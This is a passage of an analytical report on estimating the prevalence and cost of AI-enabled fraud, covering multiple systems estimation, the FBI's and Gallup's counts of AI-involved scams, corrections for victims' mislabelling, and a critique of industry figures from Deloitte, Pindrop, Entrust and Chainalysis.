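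*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method. According to the critics' reply, *Whitehead et al. Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (2020), the defenders said that the artificial data should have come from a model in which the omitted pairs were independent, and that the objection to choosing a model from the data would disqualify all statistical modelling. The critics answered that a method should work whatever the truth is. They added that this application is unusual because most of the population is missing and nobody can explain the key assumption to a non-statistician.

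Statisticians have since partly fixed the intervals. They repeated the choice of model on resampled data and obtained a wider interval for the UK, 9,300 to 14,300. In one test, such intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. The method accounts for the uncertainty from choosing a model but not for three-way dependence among the lists, so the critics' more serious objection remains.

Estimates can depend on the choice of model. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers. He proposed a Bayesian method that was more stable on the datasets he tried. Binette and Steorts found that a very small change in the threshold for adding dependence between lists widened the UK interval from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000.

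In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics advised against repeating the method, citing changes in the data sources and problems with the model. *Modern slavery prevalence estimation in the UK*, a review from the Rights Lab, the research group where Silverman works, assesses the available methods. In Policing Insight, however, the reviewers rank multiple systems estimation among the best and call for a new UK estimate.

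Dutch estimates have changed even more. Researchers first used six lists to estimate that there were 17,800 victims in 2014, with an interval of 14,000 to 23,900. Adding data from five other years reduced the 2014 estimate to 10,500. Accounting for age, sex and type of exploitation reduced it again to about 8,000, well below the original interval.

Splitting victims into groups raised the estimate in the fraud example but lowered it here. One likely reason is that labour inspectors find people in forced labour, while specialist police units find people in sexual exploitation. If each list mostly covers a different group, the lists overlap less than they would by chance, and a pooled estimate is too high. Something similar could happen with fraud if most reports to a payment app are about fake sellers and most reports to the police are about investment scams.

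The lists can also differ in whom they count as victims. Dutch border police had listed some people who crossed the border for sex work but were not necessarily exploited, and few of them were on other lists. *Monitoring Target 16.2 of the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals*, a joint study by the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC) and the Dutch government's trafficking rapporteur, therefore estimated the number of victims with and without cases known only to the border police. The difference was small. For 2014 and 2015, the estimate was 6,500 victims a year with those cases and 6,250 without them.

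Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking recorded cases over time, adjusting for known changes in detection, instead of estimating the number of unrecorded cases. UNODC objects that detection varies too much between countries and years for recorded cases to measure the real trend. The objection also applies to fraud, because a better complaint website is enough to increase reports.

### What a fraud study would need

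A fraud study could use much more complete lists than the trafficking studies had, because most victims tell a bank or payment app. Linking bank and payment app records with police records and federal complaints would probably produce thousands of matches. Random error would then be small, and the main risk would be dependence between the lists.

The first obstacle is that banks and payment apps keep their records private, but they might not need to share names. Each institution could use the same secret key to turn a victim's details into a code, and a research body could look for codes that appear on more than one list. Lyneham and colleagues did something similar with five Australian organisations, using de-identified codes to match 414 potential trafficking victims. They estimated a total of 1,567 but warned that this kind of matching has limits. If the codes have to match exactly, a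 single misspelling hides a match, and missed matches make the estimate too high.

Researchers would have to match scams as well as people. If someone tells the bank about one scam and the police about another, the person is on both lists but each scam is on only one. The date, the amount and the account that received the money would help to tell the scams apart. All the lists would need to cover the same period and use the same definition of a scam, and the federal agencies don't yet have a common definition.

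Each record should show where it came from. When IC3 passes a complaint to Sentinel, the victim appears in both databases even if they reported only once. Researchers could remove forwarded complaints from Sentinel or combine the two databases into one list. Referrals between banks and police are harder to deal with because the victim makes both reports. A model can allow for the resulting dependence between the two lists if there are enough other lists.

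Researchers should make separate estimates for different loss sizes and types of scam, provided that each group has enough matches. They could also test the method on people they already know about. In the three-list example, 180 people filed a complaint. Of these, 70 told the bank, 30 told the police and 20 told both, so the two-list formula gives 70 × 30 / 20 = 105, when the true number is 180. An analyst who saw that error would know not to trust the formula for unknown victims. Binette and Steorts recommend this kind of check, although it can't reveal anything about people on no list.

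A victimization survey could help estimate how many victims appear on no list. If it asked victims exactly which institutions, if any, they had told, it would provide a direct estimate of how reporting to one institution is related to reporting to others, with people who told nobody included. Researchers could use that estimate instead of assuming that the highest-order interaction between the lists is zero. They would still need the linked records to capture large losses, which surveys rarely catch. Victims who hide the scam from interviewers, or don't know about it, would still be missing.

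To estimate the number of AI scams, researchers would need the AI cases labeled on every list. They could copy IC3's labels to the matching bank records, but they would still not know which of the bank's other cases involved AI. If nobody can tell that a scam used AI, it will not be labeled on any list, so the estimate will leave it out, just as it leaves out victims who tell nobody.

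## Who can tell that AI was used

The FBI's report for 2025 includes its first count of complaints about AI. IC3 received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Gallup's respondents thought that 12% of scams in 2025 had involved AI. Both figures depend on victims noticing AI, which is often hard to do.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. According to Shadow AI Watch, a website about AI governance, the FBI told The Register, a technology news site, that it relies on complainants' statements and the keywords they use, and that the number of such complaints could be higher.

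A count of complaints that mention AI can include scams that didn't use it and miss scams that did. Someone who loses money on a fake "AI trading robot" will probably mention AI, even if a person typed every message. A victim who asked a chatbot whether the offer was genuine might also mention AI. But someone who still believes a cloned voice was real has no reason to mention it.

| Crime type | Complaints that mention AI | Share of complaints of this type | Share of losses of this type |
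|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence/Romance | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million in losses. It also explains why AI's share of losses is nearly twice its share of complaints, because investment fraud is unusually expensive and makes up about 19% of the complaints that mention AI, compared with 7% of all complaints. Outside investment fraud, complaints that mention AI make up 1.9% of complaints and 2.1% of losses. The totals are therefore not evidence that AI makes a given type of scam more costly.

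Victims of investment fraud mention AI 11 times as often as victims of business email compromise. Scammers may use AI more in investment fraud, but victims can also notice it more easily. A fake video of a celebrity may look odd, while an email asking the accounts department to pay a different bank account looks like any other email. Shadow AI Watch takes the low figure for business email compromise as a sign that victims greatly underreport AI. Victims may well underreport it, but the figure would be just as low if few of these scams used AI.

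The FBI makes a similar inference about investment fraud. It compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. The conclusion is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the other victims may have dealt with scammers who didn't use AI.

Age differences are ambiguous for the same reason. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Scammers may use AI less often on older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect that AI was used.

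The FBI's breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. Its rows add up to 13,496 complaints, which leaves out about 40% of the complaints that mention AI but only 11% of the money lost. The FBI does not explain the omission. If the missing complaints belong to the listed types, some of the percentages in the table are too low.

The FBI did not record AI references in 2023 or 2024, so its records can't yet show whether losses involving AI rose faster or more slowly than other losses.

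### Gallup's question

Gallup asked respondents which of a list of features the scam had included, and 12% chose AI or a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. The answers cover 472 scams, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 15%. Gallup notes that respondents decided for themselves whether a scammer had used AI, which may be difficult to judge. About four in ten of the scams had happened to someone else in the household, so the respondent may never have seen the messages or heard the calls.

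Gallup's percentage is more than five times the FBI's. One likely reason is that Gallup asked everyone about AI, whereas the FBI's count depends on victims bringing it up. A direct question prompts people to report things they noticed but would not have thought to mention, though it may lead people who noticed nothing to guess. The two sources also cover different crimes, since IC3's total includes data breaches, threats and harassment.

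### How well people recognise AI

Most of the useful experiments concern voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes work by Barrington and colleagues, who cloned voices with a commercial system. Participants thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50% if half the voices were real.

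How well people detect cloned voices varies a great deal between experiments. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies find accuracy between 60% and 80%. Accuracy depends on the voice system, the length of the recording and the listener's native language, and training can improve it. In one experiment, researchers cloned the voice of a professor the participants knew, and they correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases. Knowing the real voice may therefore not protect people from scams in which a caller imitates a relative.

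*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), the experiment closest to fraud, used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some with human voices and some with AI voices. Participants' average accuracy was below chance. They often mistook AI voices for human ones and human voices for AI. They listened for hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, which current voice systems can imitate.

Mistaking a human voice for AI matters as much for measurement as missing a clone. Because people make both errors, a count based on their judgement can be too high or too low.

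These results don't carry over directly to video or text. A fake video gives people more to check than a fake voice does. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips did not match the words, or a cough could be heard but not seen. A written message has no voice or face to examine, and a fluent email could come from a chatbot or a competent writer. We therefore can't infer how often victims recognise AI in emails from how often people recognise it in voices.

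Victims cannot detect some uses of AI. A scammer might use a language model to choose whom to contact, translate a message or write a script for a human caller to read aloud. The workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. Asking victims about AI can at best measure the uses they can detect, and for many gangs those may be far less common than the rest.

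### Correcting for wrong labels

Epidemiologists correct for medical tests that are sometimes wrong, and the same correction works for victims' reports of whether a scam used AI. It requires knowing the victims' sensitivity, which is the share of AI scams they correctly label as AI, and their specificity, which is the share of other scams they correctly label as not AI.

The observed share contains the AI scams that victims recognised plus the other scams that they mistook for AI:

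Observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 20 of every 100 scams involve AI, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%. Victims recognise AI in 8 of the 20 AI scams and wrongly suspect it in 4 of the other 80. They label 12 scams as AI, which matches Gallup's percentage, although the true share is 20%. Other error rates also give 12%:

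| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Correct labels out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 88% | 0% | 0 |
| 40% | 95% | 20% | 8 |
| 20% | 98% | 56% | 11 |

These rates are illustrative because nobody has measured them for scam victims. Gallup's 12% is therefore compatible with almost no AI scams or with AI in more than half of all scams. Specificity is especially important when AI scams are uncommon, because even a small error rate among the other scams produces many false labels. In the table, lowering specificity from 95% to 88% reduces the estimated true share from 20% to zero.

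The voice experiments suggest that the correction could be fragile. If half the recordings in an experiment are AI-generated, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. At 60% accuracy, the two add up to 120%, so the formula divides by 0.2. Each one-point error in the observed share then becomes a five-point error in the estimate of the true share. Gallup's sampling error of about 3.4 points would become about 17 points. At 50% accuracy, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

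Scam victims might be better at recognizing AI than participants in an experiment, because they may have spent weeks talking to the scammer and have since learned that the story was false. But they might be worse, because they weren't listening for AI at the time. Someone who has just read about voice cloning may also decide in hindsight that a voice distorted by a bad phone line was cloned. An analyst therefore shouldn't put laboratory error rates into the formula and treat the result as an estimate of AI fraud.

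The FBI's much lower percentage doesn't necessarily conflict with Gallup's. If 20% of IC3 complaints involved AI, and victims mentioned AI in 10% of those complaints and 0.3% of the rest, 2.2% of all complaints would mention it. The same true share can produce 12% in one record and 2.2% in another because victims answer a direct question differently from an open one.

Changes in the error rates can also hide a trend or create a false one. With a true share of 20%, a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%, the observed share is 12%. If the true share then rises to 30% but better AI voices and videos reduce sensitivity to 20%, the observed share falls to 9.5%. If instead the true share and sensitivity stay the same but news coverage makes people more suspicious and specificity falls to 90%, the observed share rises to 16%. A second year of FBI data could be affected by both problems.

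This uncertainty carries over to estimates of uplift. In the earlier example, a 12% AI-involved share gave AI-caused losses of $2.7 billion. Replacing the 12% with the three true shares in the table gives $0, $4.5 billion and $12.6 billion. This range also assumes that AI's share of scams equals its share of the money lost. Correcting a share of losses requires error rates weighted by dollars, because victims who lost their savings may look much harder for signs of AI than those who lost $50.

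### Multiplying the AI count

The Consumer Federation of America applies its multiplier of 7.1 to the FBI's $893 million as well, and estimates that AI-enabled crime actually cost $6.3 billion in 2025.

This estimate assumes that the 7.1 multiplier applies to money lost, but the multiplier for money from the same 2017 survey is about 2.2, which would give $2.0 billion. It also assumes that victims of AI fraud report as often as other victims. They might report more often if being fooled by a convincing fake is less embarrassing, or less often if they have not yet discovered the fraud.

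Even a perfect reporting rate would not correct the labels. Multiplying by 7.1 estimates the losses in complaints that would mention AI if every victim complained. It gives the AI-involved loss only if false labels and missed cases happen to cancel out. A fuller calculation is:

AI-involved loss = labelled losses × share of labels that are correct ÷ sensitivity ÷ reporting rate

All of these shares have to be shares of money. Suppose two thirds of the labelled losses really involved AI and the multiplier for money is 2.2. The AI-involved loss would then be $3.3 billion if the sensitivity is 40% and $13.1 billion if it is 10%. These inputs are invented, so it is a coincidence that the federation's $6.3 billion lies between the two results.

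Applying the same multiplier to all losses also leaves AI's share unchanged. The federation's $6.3 billion is 4.3% of its $148.2 billion total, and $893 million is likewise 4.3% of the losses reported to IC3. The $6.3 billion figure therefore adds no information about how common AI is.

Mengesha and colleagues give a second scaled-up figure in their example of investment scams that use AI-made media. They multiplied about 62,000 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 by about 20, based on the 4.8% complaint rate from the older FTC surveys, to get 1.24 million victims.

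This calculation assumes that all 62,000 complaints involved AI-made media. Mengesha and colleagues chose the category because the FBI associates this kind of fraud with synthetic media, but the FBI found references to AI in only 4,356 investment complaints of any kind. Multiplying those by 20 would give about 87,000 victims, one fourteenth of the original estimate. Neither count is right, because the 62,000 treats every case as AI and the 4,356 depends on victims recognising it.

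The 4.8% rate also describes complaints to many bodies, mostly about small frauds, whereas these 62,000 complaints went to a single agency and had average losses of about $117,000. Multiplying them by 20 gives 1.24 million victims. If those who didn't report lost as much on average, total losses would be about $145 billion, more than twice Gallup's estimate for all scams. They probably lost less, but the comparison suggests that 20 is much too high for this type of fraud.

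Mengesha and colleagues gave the 1.24 million figure in passing as an example of what the reporting rate would imply, not as a finding. They said it was impossible to tell exactly how many of the complaints involved deepfakes, and they rated the question Unclassifiable. Quoting the number without that rating gives it more weight than they did.

### Why incident databases give only a floor

Databases of AI incidents avoid multipliers by counting cases that someone has described publicly. Mengesha and colleagues searched one of them, the AI Incident Database, for the same kind of investment scam. They used a language model to check whether each entry matched the question and to estimate the lowest and highest plausible number of victims, then added up the estimates.

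| Year | Matching entries | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 | 13 | 1,101 |
| 2025 | 21 | 23 | 970,166 |

The lowest total, 23, is close to one victim per entry. It is useful only as a minimum, because it leaves out victims whom no journalist wrote about. The FBI's 4,356 investment complaints that mention AI are about 190 times that number.

The true number of victims could exceed even the highest total, which may leave out any number of people who appear in no entry. The total also depends on how the model interprets vague entries, and one or two broad stories may account for most of the 970,166. When the researchers searched the same database for chatbot conversations about self-harm, two entries describing large groups of people raised the count by four to five orders of magnitude.

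The highest total for 2025 is more than 40,000 times the lowest. From 2024 to 2025, the lowest total rose by 77%, while the highest rose about 880-fold. Neither change measures the growth of AI scams, because both depend on which stories journalists wrote and how broadly they described the victims.

Mengesha and colleagues call the recorded harm from AI a hard lower bound, since total harm can't be less than what has already occurred and been recorded. But this holds only if the AI label is right. If a reporter repeats a victim's mistaken belief that a voice was cloned, the database gains an AI scam in which no voice was cloned. The researchers compared the language model's decisions with human ones for two other questions, about driverless cars and chatbots. That comparison tested how accurately the model interpreted the entries, but not whether the entries were true.

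### Checking a sample of complaints

The FBI could measure how often complaints are mislabeled as involving AI or not by investigating a random sample in detail. The sample would have to include complaints that don't mention AI, because checking only those that do would reveal false reports of AI use but not cases where it was missed.

Suppose they draw 1,000 complaints that mention AI and 1,000 that do not. They collect whatever the victims kept, such as voicemails, videos, messages and advertisements, and remove anything that shows what the victim thought about AI. Specialists then decide whether the scammer used AI. In this invented example, they find AI in 700 of the labelled complaints and 150 of the unlabelled ones. Labelled complaints make up 2.2% of the total, so:

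True share = 2.2% × 70% + 97.8% × 15% = about 16%

The same results give a sensitivity of about 9.5% and a specificity of about 99.2%. Nearly all the estimated AI cases come from the unlabelled complaints, so a study with a limited budget should spend most of it on those. With 1,000 unlabelled complaints, the margin of error for the true share would be about two percentage points.

The specialists would often be unable to tell whether a scammer used AI. Few people record their phone calls, and a short text message may contain no trace of how it was written. Leaving out the undecided cases would bias the result if AI is harder to identify in them. Investigators could instead calculate the share twice, counting every undecided case first as not AI and then as AI. If the specialists could not decide on 300 of the 1,000 unlabelled complaints, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to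 46%.

Detection software makes mistakes too, so researchers would need to test it on scam material whose origin they already know. Seized computers and chat accounts from scam operations could supply this material and reveal AI translation and scripting that no recording would expose. Researchers could then ask the victims of those operations Gallup's question and see how many answer correctly. But the seized cases would not represent all scams, because police are more likely to reach some gangs than others.

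A survey could estimate more cheaply how often victims wrongly suspect AI by asking about old scams. If people who lost money in 2015 say that the scammer used a cloned voice or a chatbot, nearly all of them must be wrong. The share of 2015 victims who say so would give a rough estimate of the error rate for recent scams, though probably one that is too low, since people have more reason to suspect AI in a scam from last year.

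Researchers would need to repeat these checks for different types of fraud and as AI improves. They would also have to record how the scammer used AI, because they can't compare a sample where they found AI in 16% of complaints by examining voices and videos with one where they found it in 60% by reading the scammers' chat accounts.

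## What is wrong with industry figures on AI fraud, and what they are good for

Victims can often only guess whether a scammer used AI. Companies that sell fraud protection have other evidence, because they run detection software on phone calls and identity checks or trace cryptocurrency payments. Journalists and researchers widely repeat these companies' figures, and often present them as measurements of something the companies did not measure.

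Four examples show most of the problems. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. Pindrop, which screens calls to company call centres, reported in its *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) that deepfake attacks rose 1,300%. Entrust, which checks the documents and faces of people opening accounts online, reported in *The Professionalization of Fraud* that the deepfakes it detected rose 165%. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that scams linked to AI vendors took 4.5 times as much money as other scams, a figure its head of cyber threat intelligence presented to a Senate committee (Burns Koven (2026), *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*).

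| Figure | Sample | Thing counted | Denominator | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, $40 billion by 2027 | None; staff judgement about the FBI's 26 fraud types | Predicted losses to all fraud | None | $12.3 billion in 2023, with or without AI |
| Pindrop, up 1,300% in 2024 | More than 1.2 billion customer calls over two years | Deepfake attacks | None in the percentage | One attack every two days |
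| Entrust, up 165% in the year to August 2026 | Identity checks for its own customers | Deepfakes its software detected | None in the percentage | About one every eight minutes, from its other figures |
| Chainalysis, 4.5 times the revenue | Crypto scams it has identified | Cryptocurrency received | Scam operations | $719,000 per scam with no visible payment to an AI vendor |

### Deloitte's $40 billion

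Deloitte's staff gave each of the FBI's 26 fraud types a risk score for generative AI. They then assigned growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios for how far criminals adopt it. According to the methods note, they relied on historical trends and the views of Deloitte's specialists, but the note doesn't list the scores or the growth rates.

The $12.3 billion and the $40 billion are totals for fraud of every kind. Their difference of $27.7 billion isn't an estimate of what AI adds, because losses would presumably have grown without AI, and none of the three scenarios excludes it.

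Deloitte's prediction has been close so far, if it starts from the FBI's complaint totals, as the method suggests. At Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year, losses would reach $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But complaints that mention AI account for only $893 million of that, and total fraud can grow as forecast for reasons unrelated to AI. Business email compromise, which Deloitte gave as an example of fraud that AI could multiply, has hardly grown. In Deloitte's aggressive scenario, AI-driven email fraud could reach $11.5 billion by 2027, but reported losses to all business email compromise rose only from $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.0 billion in 2025.

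When Deloitte published the forecast, Quartz described the $40 billion as US banking losses. ScamVerify, a company that sells scam checks, now says global losses to "AI-enabled fraud" will rise from $12.5 billion in 2025 to $40 billion in 2027, and credits Juniper Research and Experian. The $40 billion appears to be Deloitte's number, attributed to a different source and redefined. The $12.5 billion matches an FTC figure for all consumer fraud in the United States, which Gerut (2026) reported in *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year*, an article about an Experian forecast. ScamVerify also suggests that the $12.5 billion is an undercount and that the true figure for 2025 could exceed $40 billion.

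### Surges in deepfakes

Pindrop's 1,300% figure is the rise from an average of one deepfake attack every two days to seven a day. It is unclear whether these averages cover all of Pindrop's customers together or each customer separately. Pindrop's 1.2 billion calls over two years come to about 1.6 million a day, and it classed one call in 599 as a fraud attempt in 2024, or about 2,700 a day. If the seven deepfakes a day are the total for all customers, deepfakes would make up about one in 390 of those attempts. If seven is the average for each of the 79 customers in Pindrop's long-run data, they would make up about one in five.

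Pindrop's press release for the same report (2025) uses a different baseline. It describes a rise from "one per month to seven per day", which would be an increase of more than 21,000%, but still gives the increase as 1,300%. Cyber Daily's *Fake views* (2025) repeated both the quoted rise and the 1,300% figure.

Some of the growth could also come from better detection. Pindrop trained its detector on 120 speech generators in 2023 and 500 in 2024, so the 2024 version may have caught fake voices that the earlier one missed. Synthetic voices also have legitimate uses. Pindrop found them in 0.33% of calls at the end of 2024, about twice its rate for all fraud attempts (0.17%). Even if every fraudster had used a synthetic voice, about half the calls with one would not have been fraud attempts. A customer's virtual assistant might have made the call, for example.

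Pindrop's next headline figure was a 1,210% rise in "AI fraud" during 2025. According to CIO Dive, it came from just over 50 of the company's major US customers. Pindrop doesn't give the starting number of cases, so the rise could be from 10 to 131 or from 10,000 to 131,000. The definition in Pindrop's *AI Fraud Is Surging* (2026) includes replayed and modulated voices as well as synthetic ones, although a fraudster can replay a recording without AI. Pindrop also reports that fraud without AI rose by 195%, after a rise of only 26% in all fraud attempts the year before. Ordinary fraud against large companies probably did not triple in a year, which suggests that something else changed, such as the mix of customers or the way Pindrop counts. KnowBe4's *AI-Driven Fraud Surged by 1200% in December 2025* (2026) misreported the rise over the whole year as a rise in one month.

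The number of attacks can grow much faster than the rate per check, as Entrust's figures show. Entrust reports that injection attacks, in which a fraudster feeds a fake or stolen video into an identity check in place of the live camera, grew by 224% in number but by only 40% as a rate. If both figures use the same definition, the number of checks must have grown about 2.3-fold. The 165% rise in deepfakes would then be a rise of about 15% per check.

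Entrust's headline figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Entrust's *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes* (2024) gives the frequency in its title, and the latest figure is one every three minutes. If detections rose by 165% in the last year, they were about eight minutes apart the year before. That would mean they fell by more than a third between 2024 and 2025, unless Entrust changed how it counts. The 2024 announcement also reported a 244% rise in digitally forged documents. Their share of document fraud has since fallen from 57.5% to 28.4%, and the overall rate of document fraud is the lowest in the eight years Entrust has published, even though reported deepfake detections rose in the last year.

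These are all counts of attempts, most of which presumably failed, since the software caught them. Later accounts often fail to distinguish attempts from successful fraud. On the day it launched a laboratory for making synthetic attacks, Onfido (2023), an identity-check company that Entrust later bought, announced a 31-fold rise in deepfakes. Biometric Update's *Onfido releases 2024 Identity Fraud Report and launches Fraud Lab* correctly describes this as a rise in attempts, and adds that less sophisticated fraud still made up 80.3% of all attacks. But *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023), a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes "significant financial and identity-related harm" to the same attacks.

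A company's customers are also a poor sample of businesses in general. Suppose a company runs 900,000 checks for banks, where 1% are fraudulent, and 100,000 for cryptocurrency exchanges, where 6% are. It finds 15,000 frauds. The next year it signs up more exchanges and runs 300,000 checks for them. It now finds 27,000 frauds and can announce an 80% surge, although the fraud rates at banks and exchanges have not changed. Differences between industries are large enough for this to matter. The 26% rise that Pindrop reported for 2024 combined an 8% rise at banks, falls at credit unions and brokerages, and a doubling at retailers.

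Surveys of professionals ask for opinions instead of counting cases. SAS's *Study* reports that 77% of 713 anti-fraud specialists had seen deepfake social engineering increase over two years. That figure includes those who saw only a "slight" increase, and news coverage may have influenced the specialists' answers.

### Scams that pay AI vendors

Chainalysis has the most interesting of these data, because it can see what scammers buy. Some pay for face-swapping software, deepfake tools or language models in cryptocurrency, often from Chinese-language vendors on the messaging service Telegram. Burns Koven compares scams that made such payments with scams that visibly did not:

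| | Paid an AI vendor | No visible payment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The ratio compares different criminals, and the large gangs most likely to buy specialised software would take more money anyway, which makes the ratio too high as a measure of AI's effect. But Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, so they are counted in the non-AI group even if they use it constantly. This probably makes the ratio too low.

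Burns Koven's other comparisons suggest that the first problem is serious. Scams that bought phishing kits (ready-made packages for building fake websites) were 688 times as "effective in dollar terms" as regular scams. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. A kit of website templates can't plausibly turn a $1,000 scam into a $688,000 one. Big operations buy kits, accounts and AI, so each comparison partly measures the size of the operation.

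Burns Koven reads the larger number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once, and the larger sums as a sign that it makes them more persuasive. The first may be true, but the table gives little support for the second. Dividing revenue per day by transfers per day gives about $138 per transfer with a visible AI purchase and $133 without. The extra money therefore seems to come from more payments rather than larger ones, though the calculation is rough because it divides a median by an average.

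The 4.5 figure is not a value of R, the factor by which AI multiplied what the same offenders would have taken without AI. Using it as R would attribute 78% of the money in AI scams to AI. It doesn't measure profit either, because Chainalysis counted what scams received and not what they spent. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* nonetheless called AI-enabled scams 4.5 times more profitable, and The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* called the scams with no visible payment "non-AI operations".

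### How $17 billion became an AI figure

In January 2026 Chainalysis estimated that scammers had taken $17 billion in cryptocurrency worldwide in 2025. It had identified at least $14 billion and expected to find the rest later. The total covers every kind of crypto scam, with or without AI. Chainalysis also reported that impersonation scams had grown by 1,400%. The headline of its announcement mentioned the total, impersonation and AI together.

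Other accounts soon merged the three. On the day of the announcement, TechRepublic's *AI-Powered Crypto Scams Drive Record $17B Losses in 2025* (2026) attributed the total to AI in its headline. The OECD's monitor listed the story as an AI incident, and its summary, *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), attributed $14 billion in losses to impersonation scams that used AI. A week later, Garcia (2026), in *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*, attributed the whole $17 billion to the network behind fake road-toll texts.

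By June the figure had reached the research literature. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, write that "AI-enabled impersonation scams accounted for over $17 billion". That sentence has no citation, but the one before it cites the Chainalysis announcement. The original figure does not support the claim. Burns Koven told the Senate that investment schemes and pig butchering (long-running romance and investment scams) were still the dominant categories, so impersonation cannot account for the whole total, and many impersonation scams need no AI. Other researchers can now cite the paper for a number that nobody measured, although the error is in the introduction and does not affect the paper's own study of 102,054 scam reports.

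*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) similarly cites the FBI for losses "in the billions" to fraud that uses synthetic media, but the FBI's own AI count was $893 million. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) calls the Consumer Federation of America's scaled-up estimate of $6.3 billion "measured" and adds it to the federation's total, which already includes it.

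### An older version of the argument

Security companies were publishing large loss figures long before generative AI. In 2012 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson and seven colleagues published *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, which the UK Ministry of Defence had requested after sceptics complained that earlier studies exaggerated the problem. While Florêncio and Herley criticised the surveys behind such figures, Anderson's group mainly asked what a cost figure should include.

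"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime", a 2012 paper, distinguishes criminals' earnings, victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and the cost of defence. It also separates old crimes that had moved online, such as tax fraud, from crimes that the internet had changed and crimes it had created. The paper deliberately gives no single total, because people would quote that figure without the caveats. Its best-known example is a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. The network earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam.

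The follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Both papers recommended spending less on protection bought in advance, such as antivirus software, and more on catching criminals.

Separating the costs of fraud into categories helps show what each industry figure measures. Chainalysis counts criminals' earnings, the FBI counts victims' direct losses, and Pindrop and Entrust count attempts, which don't fit any of the cost categories. What banks pay companies like Pindrop and Entrust is a cost of defence. If deepfakes force banks to spend more on defence, that extra spending is a cost of AI that a measure of stolen money leaves out, and it could be large even if few deepfakes succeed.

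### The case for using the data anyway

Companies can see fraud that no victim reports. Burns Koven explains that one identified payment to a scam can lead investigators to hundreds of payments by other victims, whether or not they have complained or even noticed. Chainalysis has also linked some cryptocurrency wallets to particular scam compounds. In its data since about 2022, payments to pig-butchering scams have dropped noticeably during Chinese New Year week, which suggests that many of the people running them take the week off. Complaint data would probably blur this kind of pattern.

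Counts of attempts are also useful, as long as nobody presents them as losses. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI investment scams because they lacked such counts. A company that uses the same method for years can also show a trend. Entrust published its falling rate of document fraud even though a rising rate would presumably have been better for business.

But a long series can still be inconsistent. Biometric Update's *Pindrop report finds 90 voice fraud attacks occur every minute* describes Pindrop's 2019 estimate for the United States. The company's 2025 estimate is one attack every 46 seconds, which is 1/69 of the earlier rate, although it reports that fraud has risen. The two estimates must measure different things.

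Chainalysis openly revises its totals as it identifies more criminal wallets. It first estimated all illicit cryptocurrency received in 2023 at $24.2 billion, then raised the figure to $46.1 billion a year later in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). Its estimate for scams in 2024 rose from $9.9 billion to $12 billion, according to ForkLog. The apparent growth in scams in 2025 therefore depends on which 2024 estimate one uses. The first estimate for 2025, $14 billion, is 41% higher than the first estimate for 2024 but only 17% higher than the revised one. The 17% in PYMNTS's headline matches the second comparison, which uses a less complete count for 2025 than for 2024.

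Outsiders could use much more of this material if companies published a few further details.

| Fault | What the company would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| Growth from a tiny base | The number of cases in both years |
| Attempts reported as losses | How many attempts succeeded and how much money they took |
| Customers treated as the population | The number of calls or checks, and separate results by industry for customers present in both years |
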